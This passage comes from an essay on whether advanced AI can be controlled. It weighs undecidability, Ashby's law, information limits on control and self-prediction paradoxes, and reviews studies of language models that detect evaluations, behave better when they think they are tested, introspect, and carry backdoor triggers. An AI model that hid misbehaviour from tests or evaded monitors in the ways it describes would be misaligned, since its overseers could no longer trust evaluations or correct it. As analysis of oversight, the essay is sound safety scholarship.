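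Pérez-Acle measured what share of safe machines a rule like Checker A's accepts, using complete sets of tiny machines. Of the 2,744 possible machines with three states, 1,850 are safe, and the rule accepts 71.9% of those. The safe machines it rejects contain the forbidden action but never reach it. With five states, the rule accepts only 47.3% of the safe machines. It rejects so many because it is very crude, and an exact check is easy for machines this small.

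Every checker, however good, fails to accept some safe programs. One such program searches for a proof, of the kind the checker accepts, that it is itself safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable checker can never accept this program, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. Rejecting it loses little, because the owner could replace it with a shorter program that also does nothing. The number of rejected programs is therefore a poor measure of how much useful behaviour is lost.

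Engineers already work this way. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the programmer must supply the proof, and the checker only confirms that it is valid, which is usually much easier than finding it. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits how much computation each transaction may use.

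Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted verification for superintelligence. They think people would want such a machine for problems like epidemics and climate change, and that these are too broad for methods that work in, say, train scheduling. That may be right, but it's a judgement about what people can usefully build, and the undecidability proof doesn't support it.

### Building from parts that halt

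*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI. It proposes building systems from a small set of components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. The property it emphasises most is that the system always stops.

Many neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so they perform a fixed number of operations and then stop. If a network's inputs are *L* bits long, someone could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> of them and check each output. A network with twenty on-off sensors as inputs would need about a million tests, which a computer could run in seconds. For a network that takes a page of text, the number of tests has more than 7,000 digits.

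The limit on the input is essential because knowing that a program always halts is not enough to settle whether it is safe. For example, a program might receive an even number greater than 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it is not. This program halts on every input, but proving that it never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

Since exhaustive testing is usually infeasible, Melo and colleagues prefer to filter the outputs. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release. If the judge rejects it, the system releases a default output that the judge is known to accept. Designers don't have to predict what the network will do, and the filter changes nothing if all the network's outputs are acceptable. Where a judge can reliably identify forbidden outputs, designers can guarantee that the system never releases one, without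 giving up any acceptable behaviour, although the system will run more slowly.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. It is easy to recognise an unlock command but hard to recognise that a proposed drug will harm people in ten years, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The guarantee also requires an acceptable default for every situation. A self-driving car in the fast lane may not have one, since stopping abruptly could kill the passengers.

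Loops cause further problems. Developers turn a language model into an agent by feeding its outputs, and the results of its actions, back to it as new inputs. Each run of the model stops, but the agent may not. A judge that examines one output at a time may also approve a hundred small bank transfers that together empty an account. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent, after a set number of steps, into a final state that no input can get it out of, which they compare to mortality. This makes the agent's behaviour decidable, but they acknowledge that it does not make the agent aligned. An agent that is certain to stop within an hour can still do a lot of damage before then.

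Gumbau Mezquita agrees that people can in principle check any one finite system, but he objects that a guarantee covering every possible finite system is again undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. He thinks a general AI needs this wider guarantee because it may modify itself into any of those systems. This is a good objection to letting an agent rewrite itself without restriction, but it has less force if every new version must keep the same filter and counter.

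### From theorems to claims about control

Haider uses several of these theorems to argue that containment is impossible. One argument begins with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Haider compares such statements to the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can't obey without disobeying it, and concludes that control by explicit commands is flawed. But soldiers can't obey that order either, and armies still command them with other orders.

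A better argument uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. Haider describes an AI that tries to build a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. The AI can't approve the successor just because the successor will also act only on proofs, since the AI would then have to trust proofs in general. This is an obstacle to trusting the successor without limit, but the AI might still prove something narrower, such as that all the successor's outputs will pass through a filter.

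Haider concludes that any verification of an AI's safety can only be probabilistic. Alfonseca and colleagues advise settling for a small error rate, and say that errors in deciding whether a machine is harmful can be made arbitrarily rare but never eliminated. A cautious checker can avoid the most serious error, accepting a harmful program, though it will still reject some harmless ones. When Checker A accepts the program for the lights, there is no chance that the program will unlock the door, as long as the checker and the hardware work properly.

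Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that people say "impossible" both when they have a mathematical proof and when they can't see any way to do something. Yampolskiy aims for a mathematical proof and concludes that the control problem is unsolvable. The halting problem and Rice's theorem don't prove it unsolvable, because they concern a checker that must handle every program, whereas a designer can choose which programs to build.

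The theorems apply more closely to his worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because its designers no longer choose the next program. They could still require a proof that each new version is harmless before it runs, and accept that some harmless improvements will fail the test. That would probably slow the system's progress, and it would work only if the system could not run a new version without permission.

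## How much constraint control needs

Making a system wait for permission is a form of constraint. The second premise, that control requires constraint, is close to true by definition, because keeping behaviour within a chosen range means ruling out behaviour outside it. But the argument against control depends on a stronger claim, that a controller must match every move the agent makes, so an agent with more options or faster reactions will always escape control. Three mathematical results seem to support this claim.

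### Counting responses

Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, the oldest of the three, in 1956. Variety is the number of distinct states or actions available to a system. Suppose a dial has six positions. An agent turns it to any position, and then a controller who can see the dial either leaves it alone or turns it three places.

| Agent's choice | Result if the controller leaves it | Result if she turns it three places |
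|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |

Under any one response, the agent's six choices lead to six different final positions. With two responses, the controller can therefore bring at most two choices to the same position, so at least three final positions remain possible whatever she does. She can limit them to three by always bringing the dial to 1, 2 or 3. If she could turn the dial by any number of places, she could always bring it to 1.

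In general, if no response leads to the same outcome from two different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Measured in bits, the controller's variety is subtracted from the agent's:

$$\log_2 6 - \log_2 2 = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$$

By the same rule, if an agent has 1,000 possible actions and its controller has 10 responses, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. An agent that keeps finding new things to do therefore seems hard to control.

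Chin and colleagues extend the law to time and place. If a guard passes a door every three minutes, an intruder has about two and a half minutes to force it, whatever the guard could do if he were there. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and apply the law to what it will do. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. Too many problems at once can also defeat a controller. A company that can deal with any one complaint may not cope with a thousand on the same day.

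The law assumes that the agent moves first and that the controller sees the move. If the agent can wait until the controller has finished, it can again reach all six positions of the dial. A controller may therefore do even worse against a quick or patient agent than the law suggests.

### What a measurement is worth

A controller with plenty of responses still has to know which one to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a letter published in 2000, compare open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, which measures the system first. They use entropy as the measure of disorder, as Conant and Ashby did, and prove that

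$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I$$

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes by measuring and then acting. The right side is the most entropy that any action could remove without a measurement, plus the information *I* that the measurement supplies, in bits. So each bit measured lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

A measurement narrows the range of possibilities by *I* bits on average. The controller then acts on the narrower range just as a controller that takes no measurements would act on the full one, so its action can't narrow the range by more bits than the best action taken without measuring could.

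Touchette and Lloyd's example is a bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. A cellar light with a button upstairs works the same way. The light is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button switches it, and the owner wants it off. If she can't see the light, pressing the button doesn't help, because the light is still equally likely to be on afterwards. With a perfect sensor, she presses only when the light is on, so she uses one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty about the light's final state, which is always off.

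Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also consider a sensor that makes mistakes. If it errs 11% of the time, the light ends up on 11% of the time, and the remaining entropy is

$$-0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$$

The sensor supplies about half a bit and the owner removes about half a bit. A sensor that is right 89% of the time is therefore worth only half as much as a perfect one. (One that is always wrong is worth a full bit to an owner who knows this, since she can reverse its readings.)

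Suppose an agent's behaviour can vary in a thousand independent yes-or-no ways, and its supervisor has time to check ten. By the bound, checking can remove at most ten of the thousand bits of entropy, however the supervisor uses the results. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy only a prerequisite of control, since a hunter who always misses can also limit entropy.

The calculation takes the sensor's error rate as given, which is reasonable for a light but less so for an intelligent agent. If an agent wanted the light on and knew when the sensor tended to fail, it would switch the light on at those moments. The owner would still believe the sensor's error rate was 11%, but the sensor would now be wrong nearly every time the light was on.

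### Keeping up with growth

The cellar light stays as it is until someone changes it, but a pole balanced on a fingertip falls unless someone corrects it, because small tilts grow. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum feedback needed to keep such an unstable system within bounds.

Suppose a deviation doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, and the controller can locate it only to within a one-metre range. After one step, the range is two metres. One bit of feedback, indicating which half contains the deviation, cuts the range back to one metre. This cancels the doubling but not the uncertainty added by new disturbances. If they add 10 centimetres per step, the range grows to 1.1 metres, then 1.2, then 1.3, without limit, so the controller needs more than one bit per step. If the deviation grew by a factor of only 1.5, one bit would be enough, and the range would settle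 at 40 centimetres.

A system with several variables can have several independent patterns of growth, which engineers call modes, and the controller must keep up with all of them at once. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, gives the standard condition for the rate *R*, in bits per step:

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

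Each λ is the factor by which one mode grows per step. Controlling two modes that grow by factors of 2 and 4 takes more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Modes that shrink don't enter the sum, because they return to the target without control.

Several groups contributed to this result. Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control under communication constraints*, worked out bounds on the feedback that different control objectives require. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, found the lowest rate for linear systems with random disturbances and imperfect observations. (In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the input, apart from any disturbances.)

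Nair and Evans let the number of possible messages vary from step to step. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed that if the number is fixed, the minimum a controller needs is the smallest whole number greater than the growth factor. A state that doubles at each step therefore needs three possible messages per step, and one that grows more slowly needs two.

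Their method also handles rare, very large shocks. Such a shock defeats a controller with a fixed measuring range, because it pushes the state so far outside the range that the controller never catches up. When growth is slower than doubling, the controller usually receives one bit showing which side of the target the state is on. On a fixed schedule, the bit instead shows whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the state. A supervisor with little time for an employee could similarly use an occasional meeting to ask whether the whole project still makes sense.

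The theorem also helps explain why a fast system is hard to control. If a deviation doubles every second, a controller that measures it every ten seconds needs more than 10 bits each time. The required rate per second is the same as with more frequent measurements, but a deviation of one millimetre grows to about a metre between measurements. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* notes that information-theoretic limits like this one hold for every controller that relies only on what has already happened, including controllers that learn.

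It's much less clear that the theorem applies to agents. It concerns linear systems whose deviations grow by a constant factor, but a driver's lateness doesn't double each day. Dubnov conjectures a version for nonlinear systems made up of several cooperating parts. Stability also differs from control because, as he points out, a machine can remain quite predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

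In the theorem, the amount of feedback needed depends on how deviations grow, not on how fast the agent reacts. An agent could react a thousand times faster than its controller and still need no feedback to stay within bounds, as long as its deviations died out on their own. A horse that shies and then calms down is easier to manage than a slower one that gets more frightened with every stride. An embezzler who uses stolen money to bribe the auditor, and then steals more, is closer to the doubling case. To apply the theorem to an intelligent agent, someone would first have to show that the agent's deviations tend to grow rather than die out.

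### Fences, coarse goals and helpers

A farmer can use a fence to contain cattle without responding separately to each thing they do. The fence is there before the cattle reach it and stays in the same place whatever they do. This is consistent with Ashby's law, which assumes that no response leads to the same outcome from two different disturbances. The fence breaks that assumption, because a cow that pushes north and a cow that pushes south both end up in the field. Similarly, if the dial had a button that set it to 1 from any position, the controller would need only that response.

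Touchette and Lloyd call actions like this many-to-one, and show that they can remove disorder without measurement. If the cellar had an ordinary off switch instead of the button, its owner could turn the light off without knowing whether it was on. The data-rate theorem also doesn't rule out fences, since it describes a state that only the controller's corrections can stop. A wall, for example, can stop a runaway cart without feedback.

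The farmer did have to learn something about cattle first, such as how high they can jump. A fence works only against the moves its builder allowed for, so it won't hold a bull that unexpectedly learns to lift the latch. Yampolskiy says there is general agreement that limits on what a superintelligence can do are temporary measures at best. His examples include restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, which are meant to detect dangerous behaviour and stop the system. Designers can also try to shape what an agent wants, so that it doesn't try to get around its limits.

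That may be the right view of superintelligence, but requisite variety doesn't justify it. A controller needs a barrier that covers every move that matters, but it doesn't have to match the agent move for move. A fence can hold a bull that has a million moves if it stops them all, whereas an animal with only two moves gets out if one of them opens the gate. A more intelligent agent may well be better at finding a move that the barrier doesn't cover.

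Less demanding goals also reduce the variety a controller needs. If positions 1, 2 and 3 of the dial are all acceptable, the controller with two responses has complete control. But this depends on which three positions are acceptable. If they were 1, 2 and 4, the agent could win by choosing 3, because the controller can only leave the dial at 3 or turn it to 6. Ashby's law gives the minimum number of responses a controller needs, and she can have that many without having the right ones.

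The amount of measurement needed falls in the same way. Suppose a trolley is equally likely to be anywhere on an eight-metre rail, and the controller can push it any distance. She needs log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits about its position to bring it reliably within a chosen one-metre section, but only 1 bit for a four-metre section. If a deviation doubles at every step, though, she needs more than 1 bit per step to keep it within a kilometre for ever, just as she does to keep it within a metre. If she gets less than that, the wider limit only gives her more time before she fails.

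A controller can also increase her variety by using machines. A circuit breaker cuts off a dangerous current far faster than any person could, and it does so without the attention of the electrician who fitted it. A pilot chooses an altitude and leaves the many small corrections to the autopilot. Chin and colleagues remark that people and technology often sense and act together in this way. Ashby's law still applies, but to the combined variety of the controller and her devices. Ten devices with two settings each, for example, have 1,024 possible combinations.

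Helpers can also reduce the centre's work by coordinating among themselves. Dubnov tested this in a simulated walker with four limbs and a weak central controller that corrected its course. Each limb used its own force reading in one version and readings from the other three limbs in the other. When one limb and the central controller both stopped working, the walker's average distance from its path late in the run was 2.40 in the first version and 1.61 in the second. When only the central controller stopped working, the distances were nearly the same (0.63 and 0.62). Sharing readings made up for part of the damage here, but this was one simulated machine, so the result doesn't show that sharing always helps.

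The controller must be able to control her helpers. This is easy with a circuit breaker, which does only one thing. It's harder if the helper has to be as versatile as the agent it watches, because the controller may then have the same problem with the helper that she had with the agent.

### What constraint removes

Constraining what an agent does can make the results more varied, because agents are usually controllers too. Suppose a driver may run into six kinds of trouble, such as a closed road or a wrong address, and has six ways of responding. She can always deliver the parcels on time, but only by choosing a different response for each kind of trouble. To make its drivers more predictable, the company then allows only two of the six responses. If the assumption behind Ashby's law holds here, at least three different outcomes are now possible for the parcels.

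Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, which is how well the goals of a part fit those of the whole. Rules that enforce alignment typically reduce the variety an agent can use. If an owner sets a heating system never to run at full power, it saves fuel in a normal winter but may not keep the house warm in a blizzard. They add that the trade-off doesn't always hold, because an agent sometimes needs more variety to serve another's goals.

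Some constraints prevent no useful behaviour, such as a company's ban on drivers selling its vans. But many actions are useful in one situation and harmful in another. A driver who leaves her route may be avoiding a flood or stealing the load. A flat ban on detours prevents some thefts but loses some parcels to the flood. A rule that allows detours only when the road is closed avoids most of that loss, but somebody then has to check whether the road is closed. Keeping more of the useful behaviour therefore tends to require more measurement, and the supervisor who can check only ten things in a thousand may have to rely on flat bans.

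Constraint has the greatest drawbacks when nobody can list what the agent might do. A controller can forbid the actions she knows to be harmful and accept that the agent may find other harmful ones. Or, like Checker A, she can allow only the actions she knows to be safe, which also excludes every good idea she hasn't thought of.

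## Agents that model themselves

An agent that knows what its controller expects can deliberately do something else, which is a different problem from an agent merely having many options. Suppose a dispatcher tells a driver he predicts she will take the bridge. If she dislikes being predictable, she will take the tunnel, and if he had predicted the tunnel, she would have taken the bridge. She can do this because her self-model lets her represent both his forecast and the alternative. Self-modelling is the first of the three capacities in the third premise, and this is the simplest way it could defeat a controller's understanding.

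### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a predictor that must announce its prediction to an agent that always does the opposite. The prediction P and the agent's later action A are each either 0 or 1, and the prediction is correct if P = A. Because the agent always makes A = not-P, a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

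An agent doesn't have to be clever, or have any special kind of freedom, to defeat a prediction of its behaviour. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with two lights that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". A predictor who knows exactly how the box is wired can work out what it will do with someone else's prediction. She fails only when the box receives her own prediction, so more knowledge of the box wouldn't help her.

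Calculating faster wouldn't help the predictor either. Some philosophers in the 1960s imagined a race in which the predictor revises her forecast, the agent revises its plan, and whoever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the predictor can win only by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction.

None of this conflicts with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever she can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out in advance that the agent's action will be 1, but she can't print that answer. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by counting equations. The laws already fix both P and A, so requiring P = A adds a third equation for two unknowns, and the three together may have no solution. An observer outside the universe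 wouldn't have this problem, because the laws would not already fix their prediction. Astronomers predicting Jupiter's motion are nearly in that position, since their calculations have almost no effect on the planet.

The philosopher Karl Popper had tried to prove something stronger in 1950, that no machine can fully predict its own future, even under classical physics. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise them, two of his three arguments rest on the difficulty a machine has in holding complete information about itself, including its own act of describing itself. The third uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain undecidable question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an engineer could build the machine to answer every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy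 to predict.

Donald MacKay argued in the journal *Mind* in 1960 that a forecast can be correct for everyone except the person it describes. In his talk *Man as a Mechanism* (1959), he imagined a scientist who can see what a man's brain is doing and writes it down for him. If the note is about his breathing, reading it may excite him and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this and write down the rate that will be right afterwards. If the note describes the part of the brain that takes in the note, MacKay thought that no such allowance was possible, because the brain would already have to be in the state that reading the note would produce. The man would be wrong to believe the note, even though it was accurate until he read it.

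MacKay's argument is about very detailed descriptions of the brain, which controllers rarely need. Telling a man that he will have porridge tomorrow changes his brain, but he may well have porridge anyway. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines an agent reading a computer's forecast of his own decision and concludes that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. The same reply works here, because reading the forecast makes the original calculation out of date, but an updated calculation may give the same decision. Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that a person could even read a complete and correct book of his own life without falsifying it. Rummens and Cuypers allow that such a book is possible, but only if every passage happens to stay true once he reads it, which they regard as a quirky exception.

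By contrast, Victor Gijsbers argues in *The Paradox of Predictability*, which Takács discusses, that an agent can defy a prediction even if nobody announces it. If the agent can run the same algorithm as the predictor, it can calculate the prediction itself and then do the opposite. This is how Contrary defeats Predictor in the proof about the halting problem, and Gijsbers thinks that the halting problem underlies every case of the paradox. He argues that even a predictor outside the universe would fail if it used an algorithm that the agent could run.

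Stefan Rummens replies in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) that some cases involve nothing undecidable, and that Gijsbers's own case is too artificial to reveal much about people. He seems right on both points. A box that swaps red and green is clearly decidable, and a driver can't run a copy of her dispatcher's mind. The case is less artificial for software, because a program might well obtain a copy of the program that checks it.

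Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox shows. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that all existing solutions are inadequate, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This dispute largely doesn't matter for control, because an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do is easy to control. If the dispatcher wants the driver to take the bridge, he only has to tell her that she will take the tunnel. He can't announce a correct forecast, but he can drive her into whichever state he wants, which is all that Dennett's definition requires.

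This trick fails once the driver notices it and starts responding to his forecasts as she pleases. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people have this "take-it-or-leave-it control" over any forecast of their behaviour that they learn about. Such an agent is harder to steer than a contrarian because it has no fixed response to forecasts.

### Forecasts that stay true

Economists have faced the same problem, since published forecasts affect elections and markets. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon showed that some public forecast will come true if people respond to forecasts continuously, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the response jump. That forecast is a fixed point, a value that a process returns unchanged.

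Suppose the dispatcher announces a probability *p* that the driver will take the bridge, and *f*(*p*) is the actual probability once she has heard him. If he announces 0, the actual probability can't be lower than the forecast, and if he announces 1, it can't be higher. So if *f* has no jumps, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 must equal the actual probability that results from announcing it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon used, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

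For a driver who is slightly suggestible, let

$$f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3\,p$$

The forecast is true when *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, so *p* = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57. The dispatcher could find this number without knowing the formula. If he announces 0.4 for long enough, he will find that she takes the bridge 52% of the time. If he then announces 0.52, she will take it 55.6% of the time, and if he announces 0.556, she will take it 56.7% of the time. Each error is 30% as large as the one before. This is feedback again, and he doesn't need a theory of why she listens to him to use it.

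The table compares her with three other drivers. The strict contrarian takes the bridge if the forecast is below 0.5 and the tunnel otherwise. The random contrarian takes the bridge with probability 1 − *p*. The fatalist takes the bridge with probability *p*, as forecast.

| Driver | Actual probability after hearing *p* | True forecasts | Probabilities the dispatcher can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
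| Suggestible | 0.4 + 0.3*p* | About 0.57 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Strict contrarian | 1 if *p* < 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | 0 or 1 |
| Random contrarian | 1 − *p* | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fatalist | *p* | All | 0 to 1 |

The strict contrarian has no fixed point because her response jumps at 0.5. The random contrarian has one, but it's useless for steering because a truthful dispatcher has to announce 0.5 every day.

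The last column shows the reachable set when the dispatcher may announce anything, true or false. Both contrarians are easier to influence than the suggestible driver, as long as they keep reacting to what he says. So whether a true forecast exists is a separate question from whether forecasts can control someone. The fatalist is the only driver for whom the dispatcher can both choose the outcome and tell the truth.

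One criticism of Simon's argument, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), is presented as a refutation. An obvious worry is that people don't respond continuously to forecasts. A driver either takes the bridge or doesn't, and only her probability of taking it can change smoothly. Similarly, an election result is a whole number of votes. These discrete outcomes matter less in a large electorate. If no small change in the forecast sways more than one voter, some published forecast will be accurate to within about a vote. But if thousands of people switch when the forecast puts a candidate above 50%, there may be no forecast that is even roughly right.

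Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a true forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason to announce a different one. People often reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which honesty gets the best score on average. This is guaranteed only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* examines AI forecasters whose predictions do affect it. In the case of the suggestible driver, suppose the dispatcher's penalty is the square of the gap between his forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for the bridge and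 0 for the tunnel. The true forecast, 0.571, gives him an average penalty of 0.2449. If he announces 0.625 instead, she takes the bridge with a probability of 0.5875, and his average penalty falls to 0.2438. His forecast is now slightly wrong, but it makes her a little more predictable, which lowers his penalty by more than the error raises it. Training a forecaster with this rule would therefore teach it, to a small degree, to influence the outcome.

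### Secret forecasts and tests

A dispatcher who keeps his forecast secret avoids the paradox, because the driver can't defy a forecast she doesn't know about. But a controller usually wants to act on his forecasts, and his actions may reveal them. If the company privately expects a driver to resign and starts training a replacement, she may notice the trainee. Rummens likewise says in his reply to Gijsbers that using secret knowledge of the future brings the predictor back into contact with the agent.

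A controller can secretly forecast what a computer program will do by running a copy somewhere harmless and watching it. The forecast should be very good, since the copy and the original are the same program, but it only applies to test inputs that the program can't tell apart from real ones. A program that recognises the test can behave well there and differently elsewhere, even if it is never told the forecast.

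Language models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

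Asking a model whether it is in a test may make it consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored, a problem that spontaneous remarks avoid. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model raised the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate could have been higher. More capable models may well be better at recognising tests.

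There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also included more statements that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such statements to the reasoning and more common when they removed them. Some of the improvement may therefore have been specific to tests.

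Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%), so a tester who takes the result at face value will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the same wrong estimate.

An agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help the controller. A driver who thinks any parcel might contain a tracker has a reason not to steal any of them. An agent that can't reliably distinguish tests from real use has a similar reason not to misbehave, so long as it cares about the consequences of failing a test. The controller therefore benefits from making tests realistic and making real use look a little like a test. This deterrent weakens as the agent gets better at telling the difference, or if a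 single real opportunity matters enough to the agent to outweigh any number of failed tests.

### What an agent can know about itself

An agent that wants to get round its controller also has to rely on its self-model, and a self-model can only be so good. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives some of the limits without assuming anything about how the agent works. It defines an inference device as anything that has various possible settings and gives a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setting guarantees the right answer. People, computers and measuring instruments can all be inference devices.

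No device can infer everything, because no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Two devices whose settings are independent also can't both infer each other's answers. Suppose Ann and Bob could. Ann sets herself to answer whether Bob's answer is yes, and Bob sets himself to answer whether Ann's answer is no. Then Bob is wrong whenever Ann is right. If Bob says yes, Ann also says yes, so Bob should have said no. If Bob says no, Ann also says no, so Bob should have said yes.

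A controller and an agent therefore can't both be infallible predictors of each other. The theorem doesn't determine which of them will fail, and both could still be right nearly all the time. It also gives no advantage to the more intelligent one, because the same contradiction arises even if Bob is a very simple device and Ann is a genius.

Seth Lloyd, who helped derive the information-theoretic bound on control, shows in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012) that the limits on checking programs also apply to deciders whose reasoning is as flexible as general computation. Even when a decider has a time limit, a fully general method of predicting its decisions must sometimes take at least as many steps as the decision itself. Deciders often have to work through a decision to find out what it will be, and Lloyd thinks this helps explain why people feel free even if the world is deterministic.

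Lloyd's limit concerns the number of computational steps a prediction takes, rather than the time. A controller with a faster computer might therefore run the agent's whole decision process before the agent finishes it, as long as she has a copy of the process and of everything that will influence it. The agent cannot run its own process ahead of itself in this way, so the controller could know the decision before the agent does.

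Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, start from a very general model of how physical systems interact. They prove that a system can't obtain a complete representation of itself by giving one of its parts more power to observe, represent or control the rest. Similarly, if a company hires an auditor to record everything it does, the auditor becomes part of the company, and her records leave out how she keeps them. Hiring a second auditor to record the first one's work would leave the second one's work unrecorded. Fields and colleagues conclude that self-representation can at best be heuristic, meaning good enough for some purposes but not complete or exact.

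An agent may need only a heuristic self-model to cause trouble for its controller. McCarthy's robot could plan its painting without representing any of its circuits, and a driver can defy a forecast without knowing anything about her neurons. But an agent with a self-model does not necessarily know itself better than its controller does. A driver may sincerely believe that she is punctual when the company's records show that she is late every Friday.

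### Asking the agent

Researchers have tested how accurately language models can describe themselves, with mixed results. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect them. He first found the pattern of activity for a concept by comparing it with the model's activity for other concepts. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and added the pattern during an unrelated conversation. To pass, the model had to report an injected thought and name it. The conversation contained no clue, so the model couldn't get the answer from its own earlier text.

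Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the most favourable depth and strength. It hardly ever reported a thought when he had injected nothing. It missed injections that were too weak and gave confused answers when they were too strong. So the model had some access to its own states, but a controller who relied on its reports would miss most of those states.

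Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Performance collapsed when they asked the model to pick the concept from a list or changed how they asked whether an injection had happened. But it could rate an injection's strength on a four-point scale with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

A model can also hold information about its own behaviour that outsiders find hard to learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, and a second to predict the first one's answers from a record of its behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. The researchers found this advantage for simple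 properties of short answers, but not on more complex tasks.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe habits they had picked up in training. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on choices between gambles in which the right answer was always the riskier one, though the examples never described this as taking risks. When asked to describe itself, the model used words like "bold". Models trained to write insecure code gave their own code lower marks for security. Other models had a backdoor, a habit that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In multiple-choice questions, these models could sometimes recognise that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but they generally couldn't name the trigger when asked for it directly.

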